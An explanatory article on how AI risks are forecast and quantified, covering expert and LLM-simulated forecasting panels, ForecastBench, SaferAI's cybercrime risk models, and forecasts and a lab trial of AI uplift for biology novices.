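A misunderstood question can distort the results without anyone noticing. For the first LEAP report, panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened. In that November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues instead wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

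The two questions can have quite different answers. An expert might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose that description if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is the best answer if the researchers score by squared error, as LEAP does. If they used absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, because that is the most likely outcome. At least one superforecaster later admitted to answering as if the question were about the probability of rapid progress, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

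After readers objected, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made sense to ask about a vote, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but researchers can count votes and score forecasts against them. However, the 23% can't be used to combine the panel's later forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk, because that requires the probability of each scenario, including the moderate one.

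The exact definition of the event also matters. In wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who read only the headline forecast might well have thought the suspension counted.

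Saeri and colleagues had similar trouble despite testing their severity scale on six experts beforehand. During the trial they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" that a loss of $50 billion would fall into. They also omitted the risk to AI systems' welfare from their main charts, because some experts had rated harm to the AI systems and others had rated harm to people.

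### Panels of language models

A Delphi study is too slow and expensive for a risk model with hundreds of uncertain quantities, especially if the evidence changes every few months. Lorenz and Fritz therefore replaced the experts with a language model, which they instructed to answer as five specialists with different backgrounds and points of view. Each simulated specialist gets the same evidence and produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another copy of the model acts as the facilitator and summarises the arguments without attributing them, and the specialists then revise their estimates. The analyst can quickly repeat the whole procedure after removing a piece of evidence or changing an assumption.

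Most quantities in a risk model have no known true value, so the researchers tested the panels on results they could check. For three cybersecurity benchmarks, they withheld one AI agent's result at a time and asked the panels to estimate it from the other agents' results, in a single round without feedback. For panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents' results.

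When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks turned negative. The panels had therefore been relying mainly on knowledge of the agents, not just patterns in the numbers. That is reassuring, but it also suggests they will do worse on agents stronger than those they know. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the withheld agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and anyone forecasting the next frontier model is in the same position.

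The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. An analyst who treated them as 90% ranges would greatly understate the uncertainty in a risk model.

The researchers also used simulated panels to repeat three earlier studies of human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. In a study of ransomware, the written rationales showed the researchers that one question was ambiguous. With clearer wording, the simulated panels gave consistent estimates. Simulated panels can agree with experts and still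 be wrong, since a model trained on experts' writing may repeat their mistakes. Five roles played by one model are also less independent than five people, so agreement among them is weaker evidence.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters

The accuracy of language models on ordinary forecasting questions is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute reported the result in a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

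A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Values that high are compatible with equal accuracy, but they would also be compatible with a moderate difference.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The paper points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the institute has to adjust scores statistically to compare forecasts on different questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has shown that teams consistently do better than individuals. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, depend much more on data than on political judgement. Earlier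 that year, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quoted a LEAP panellist who warned that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

A more serious concern is that forecasters on ForecastBench can copy market prices. For each market question, they see a price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and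 only 57 of their market questions had resolved, so their lead over the market is uncertain too.

The institute's basic test models, which lack the research tools of the leading entries, scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it. The gap matters for risk assessment because the quantities that analysts need usually have no market price.

Live contests have since strengthened the case for parity. Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Human and AI entrants faced the same questions over the same period, so the complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

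Risk analysts mostly need answers to other kinds of question, many of them conditional. An earlier test by the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder. LEAP's experts gave catastrophe a higher probability under rapid progress, but that doesn't mean slowing AI down would remove the whole difference. Rapid progress might be more likely where governments regulate little, and weak regulation could raise the risk by itself. The institute is using a strategy game to test whether AI systems can separate cause from correlation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

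AI systems' long-range forecasts are almost untested. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because they start from how often similar things happened in the past. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the institute said that the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply for each.

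## Risk models: from a capability to an amount of harm

A risk model describes the steps from an AI capability to a harm and quantifies them. Analysts use it to combine evidence, such as benchmark scores and experts' probabilities, into one estimate, such as how much damage criminals using AI will do in a year.

A benchmark score measures a capability rather than a risk. If a new AI model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and its predecessor solved 20%, the damage from hacking may hardly change, or it may rise tenfold if the new model can complete the one step at which most attacks used to fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which produces a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence.

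Scores on safety benchmarks need the same conversion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which a model fails a test by how common the situation is in real use and by how much harm a failure does. An assistant that is rude in 10% of tests may do less harm than one that gives fatal medical advice in 0.01%. The result is only meant to have the right order of magnitude.

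### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it down into more ordinary events whose probabilities they can estimate, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the research organisation SaferAI, recounts how the method first took hold in nuclear power. Regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators needed numbers to argue instead that such an accident was sufficiently improbable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic attempt to estimate that probability, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975.

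The study used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one fault, such as a burst pipe, and traces what follows, depending on whether each safety system works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the study as the first large-scale use of both.

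Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both pumps is 1 in 10,000. But if both pumps run on one power supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing cooling is about 1 in 900. The shared cause then accounts for most of the risk, and an analyst who overlooked it would underestimate the total by a factor of eleven.

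The Reactor Safety Study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected its findings. But the study had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that same year developed from such events. The commission later set a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a stricter limit from aviation. Failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

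Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that none relies on probabilities alone. Each also requires firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI, because training rather than design determines how a model works. Estimating probabilities for AI is difficult too. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the classical methods require engineers to list the possible failures in advance, but a general-purpose AI model can fail, or help someone do harm, in ways that nobody has listed.

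### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI published an adaptation of these methods to AI. Murray and colleagues set out the adaptation in six steps, using cybercrime as their main example.

An analyst begins by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues suggest lists that give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they drop unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military network, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI is likely to make easier.

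The second step is to build the causal chain. Each scenario has four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Counting actors and attempts separately distinguishes AI that draws in new criminals from AI that lets existing ones work faster. The analyst then breaks down the chance of success by stage of the attack, such as gaining entry to a network, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Narrow questions about each factor or stage are easier for experts to answer and easier to match to a benchmark. But an analyst who spells out particular routes will miss some that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have considered.

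The next step is to estimate the baseline, the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI. The estimate uses incident reports, case studies and statistics, mostly from before criminals had adopted AI widely, and a specialist reviews every figure. To test the review, SaferAI replaced three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three.

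The fourth step is to pick key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence about a factor. Indicators could come from incident reports or from trials that compare people working with and without AI, but SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks because they are cheap and repeatable. A benchmark must be relevant to the factor, and the best models must still score well below the maximum. SaferAI chose two from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

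In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the factors. For each factor, they consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they use the IDEA protocol to estimate what the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably do. The estimates form a curve, so an analyst can later read off a value for a new model's score without consulting the experts again. The curve also covers scores that no model has yet reached, so analysts can use it to forecast. But the method takes a lot of work. A scenario with ten factors and five tasks for each requires 50 estimates from every expert, and SaferAI spent eight weeks and $10,000 on one scenario.

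### Combining the factors

The last step is to put the factors together. In its simplest form the calculation is

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $50 million of damage a year. Now suppose AI gives a modest amount of help with everything:

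| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly harm | $50 million | $138 million | 2.8 |

The harm almost triples, although three of the four factors rise by only a fifth. The increase in the chance of success may come from smaller gains at each stage of an attack. An attack with five stages, each with a 55% chance of success, succeeds 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If the chance at each stage rises to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

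Small errors multiply in the same way. If each factor's true value with AI is 20% below the estimate, the harm is $57 million rather than $138 million, and nearly all of the apparent effect of AI disappears.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to find out how much such errors matter. Software draws a random value for each factor from the experts' range, picking likelier values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the analyst uses the distribution of results to estimate, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. If each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and by a factor of 16 when they all go in the same direction.

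Errors are often in the same direction, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect many attempts from each. Suppose one expert estimates 50 actors with 5 attempts each, and another estimates 150 actors with 15 each. Their totals are 250 and 2,250 attempts, which average 1,250. If software instead chose an expert at random for the number of actors, and again for the attempts per actor, the total would average only 1,000. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values in each run from one expert.

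They arrange the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities directly influence which others. For each quantity, the network stores probabilities for every combination of values its direct influences can take. When the analyst enters a benchmark score, the software recalculates everything that depends on it. A network can also represent shared causes, like the power supply in the reactor example. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each stage then has an average success rate of 50%. Treating the stages as independent gives a 25% chance of completing both, but the true figure is 41%, because the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly skilled.

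Detailed networks quickly become unmanageable. For a quantity with ten yes-or-no influences, someone has to estimate probabilities for 1,024 combinations. SaferAI therefore keeps its networks simple. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage assuming that the attacker has passed the earlier ones, which captures some of the dependence between stages. But the number of actors in these networks doesn't depend on the chance of success, even though more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it started to succeed more often.

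### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from hobbyists sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different specialists and had one human expert check for implausible answers.

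They compared three situations: no AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI able to do all the tasks from the two benchmarks. The best AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for fraudulent emails, which the simulated experts thought AI could help to personalise. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical AI. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, so a forecaster who looked only at whether attacks succeed more often would miss much of the effect.

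The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected harm fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the mean as

(lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6

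Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 30, with 2 as the most likely value. The mean is 6.5. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between 1 and 5, the mean drops to 2.3. Expected harm falls by almost two-thirds, although the most likely value is still 2.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. It may have grown because the hardest tasks stood for AI that nobody had yet seen in use. Some answers also suggest that the exercise was difficult. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless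 of difficulty.

On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from AI that could do a harder task, which makes no sense, because they had been told that it could do all the easier ones too. If they were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, those results are too low. But the humans may have overestimated, and there are no outcomes yet to check the estimates against.

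Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. That is reasonable when a conclusion holds under different assumptions. However, the two apparent decreases show that even the direction of an effect can depend on how a simulated expert sets its ranges.

### Baselines and shortcuts

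To estimate how much harm AI adds, an analyst first needs to know how much there is without it, and this is uncertain even for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which uses SaferAI's approach to compare companies' safety commitments, starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. If AI increased worldwide damage by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year on the central estimate, and the 90% range would give $1 billion to $10 billion.

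Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use on the developer's servers, lower if only vetted users have access, and potentially higher if the developer publishes the weights. They describe their values for these factors as illustrative. When they tried the same approach on biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

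Few other models of this kind have been published. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers. It divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. A benchmark can provide evidence about capability but little about willingness, so GovAI drew on historical cases and a pilot survey of experts.

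A proposal from January 2026 would replace some of the expert judgement with statistics. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, start from experiments in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without. The uplift, U, is the first group's performance divided by the second's. If people complete 20% of a task alone and 50% with AI, U is 2.5. Such experiments can take months, by which time newer models are available. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore use regression, which finds the weights that best relate known uplifts to the same models' benchmark scores:

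U ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone, and run human experiments only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set level.

There is not yet enough data to do this well. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks and scoring. Ruan and colleagues found that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so nine ratios could not show which benchmarks matter. If nobody can do a task without AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning of a new capability, but it can't go into the regression, so the formula would not cover some of the most worrying cases.

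### What the numbers can hide

Critics of quantitative risk models worry about false precision. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, whose results can change sharply with small changes in poorly supported assumptions. More detailed models also have more possible correlations to estimate, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Most current models treat all the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. One alternative is to report risk in broad bands, each covering an order of magnitude or more, which avoids suggesting more accuracy than the evidence supports.

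A risk model also covers only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. Such estimates can help to compare two defences, but not to show that a system is safe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can yet conceive of some of the relevant events, so even the most careful list would be incomplete. Even within a listed scenario, SaferAI's method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, because experts estimate a typical value and a range around it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those losses separately.

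Attackers and defenders also react to each other. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it, and their victims will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out both reactions. Holding defences constant while AI improves could make the estimates too high, and ignoring the extra criminals could make them too low. A Bayesian network can't easily represent this feedback loop, because its arrows can't lead back to where they started. Analysts could add separate versions of each factor for successive months, or rebuild the model often, but both require many more estimates.

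The benchmarks also saturate. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved around 55% to 60%. Once models solve every task, they all get the same estimated risk. SaferAI is adding other indicators, including simulated networks that an AI agent has to attack from beginning to end. If evaluations fail to bring out a model's full ability, every factor that depends on them will be too low at once.

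SaferAI's main reply is that explicit numbers let people see exactly where they disagree. If two experts both call a risk "significant", they may not notice that one is imagining 100 attackers and the other 10,000. With a number for each factor, a reviewer can challenge one figure and work out how much the total would change. SaferAI cites the Reactor Safety Study as a precedent, because it was useful even though its estimates were contested. But nuclear engineers could improve their models with records of how often pumps and valves fail, while AI risk analysts have few comparable records.

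A critic commenting on SaferAI's post suggested asking experts directly for the total yearly damage. The critic argued that experts who know the field would allow for profitable attacks attracting more criminals and for defenders responding, while a rigid formula leaves these effects out. The critic also argued that if experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and a structure chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so experts giving a single total might be picturing quite different scenarios. It cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the estimates, but acknowledged that recombining the parts might lose the gain. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the detailed models, but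 hasn't had the time or money.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different structures. If two of them give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same defence as most effective, a decision-maker can act on the ranking. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if their inputs come from the same experts, and weaker still if the inputs come from language models, which may have the same blind spots as the systems whose risk they are estimating.

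Real outcomes would be a better test. SaferAI hasn't yet checked its models against incident data, but one of them implies that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can do every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. But the increase would still be hard to attribute to AI of a particular ability, because the AI available to criminals keeps improving during the period in which attacks are counted.

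## A test case: forecasts of AI-assisted biological risk

Ransomware attacks are common enough to count, but nobody can wait for a series of epidemics to test a biological risk model. Researchers have, however, been able to check forecasts of two steps that come before the harm. Forecasters predicted when an AI model would match expert virologists on a written test, and later how much AI would help beginners with real laboratory work. Models matched the virologists years earlier than most forecasters expected, but helped the beginners less than expected.

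### The forecast of harm

For the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants also gave conditional forecasts, which assumed that AI models had reached particular abilities or that certain safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

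| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

A yearly risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5% means one every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The safeguards in the last row are a package in which developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round their refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert expected this package to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Nobody has tested this forecast, and it doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download.

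In the second and third rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk if half of all non-experts could make a live virus than if a model scored well on the test. The difference is too small to mean much by itself, but one would expect the first risk to be much higher, because being able to make a live virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. Perhaps the experts assumed that a model able to pass the test would soon be a capable laboratory assistant too.

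### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 questions developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and others. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The test is meant to measure practical knowledge that experienced researchers pass on to colleagues but seldom write down. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

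Williams and Righetti's team had set the bar at the best of five teams, which is higher than the average virologist. The median participant expected AI to reach it only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Now that a model had passed the test, the median expert's answers implied a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But when the institute later questioned another group about a slightly broader event, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, the median was again 0.3%. This suggests that people who see a model pass a test early may decide that the test was less important than they had thought, although the groups had different members, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent. If so, it is risky to apply a conditional forecast automatically once its condition is met.

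### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test, run in the summer of 2025, of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no protocols.

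The three core tasks, of five in total, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Together they served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the chance from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

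The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports higher success rates with AI on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, though the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group did slightly worse on assembling DNA (16% against 18%). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The pooled result still makes a very large effect unlikely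 and a modest one plausible.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each group would complete the core tasks. These were the median answers (the ratios are simply one median divided by the other):

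| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group overestimated how well the beginners would do and how much the AI would help them. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists may have been furthest off because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner.

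A risk model also needs the ratio, however, and the virologists forecast it best. Their forecast of 1.3 was close to the pooled estimate of 1.4 and nearer to the observed 0.8 than any other group's. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so one trial is weak evidence for preferring forecasting skill to subject knowledge, or the reverse.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower in the second round, but by then the participants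 had also seen each other's forecasts, so the narrowing can't be attributed to the trial alone.

Why did such a surprising result move the estimates so little? The forecasters' answers about imaginary future trials give a clue. If 5% of people with AI completed the core tasks, the median risk was 0.3%. If 25% did, while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, it was 0.7%, and if 50% did, it was 1.3%. A straight line comes close to all three:

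risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (percentage who succeed with AI)

This formula is only a rough fit to three medians, and nobody in the survey used it. It implies that a 0.2% risk would remain even if no beginner ever succeeded, which makes sense because the question included accidental releases from laboratories and because trained biologists could cause an outbreak without AI. Under the formula, a fall in the expected success rate from 27% to 5% would still have cut the risk by more than half, from about 0.74% to 0.3%. The actual change was much smaller, perhaps because many forecasters had never based their first estimate on what beginners could do.

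The forecasts of harm themselves will be very hard to check, like other forecasts of rare catastrophes. Even if the yearly risk is 1.5%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86%.

### Between the test score and the laboratory

A model's correct answer helps a beginner only if the beginner can get it from the model, recognise that it is right and carry out the procedure by hand. Some of the benefit is lost before any lab work begins. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the virology test on their own. In a study from February 2026, beginners using AI scored 28%, which is still above the experts' average.

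AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying their odds of a right answer by about four. An analyst who used that figure to estimate the uplift in laboratory work would have greatly overestimated it for the models of mid-2025.

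One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing something or watching it done. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that bad advice had also played a large part. The task they studied begins with planning at a computer and ends with work at the bench. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned correctly, but only 12 of them finished, which suggested that poor manual skill had stopped the rest. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench was perhaps 41%, not 21%.

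If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This estimate is generous, since those who planned well were probably also more careful in the lab, but it shows how much the trial's result could depend on errors that a better model would not make.

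Beginners were poorly equipped to notice such errors. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

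### Skilled users and newer models

Nearly all the participants were beginners, unlike the people most capable of causing an epidemic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but the trial had too few experienced participants to test the idea properly.

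Luca Righetti, who worked on both the trial and the 2025 forecasting study, argues in a post for METR that researchers should start designing trials with expert teams now. These trials will be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Righetti also doesn't know whether trials overstate or understate what happens in the real world. Participants in this one didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would stop some people. But they could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work.

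A trial's results also go out of date quickly. This trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and it cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model between trials. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can reverse, so it excludes models whose weights are published.

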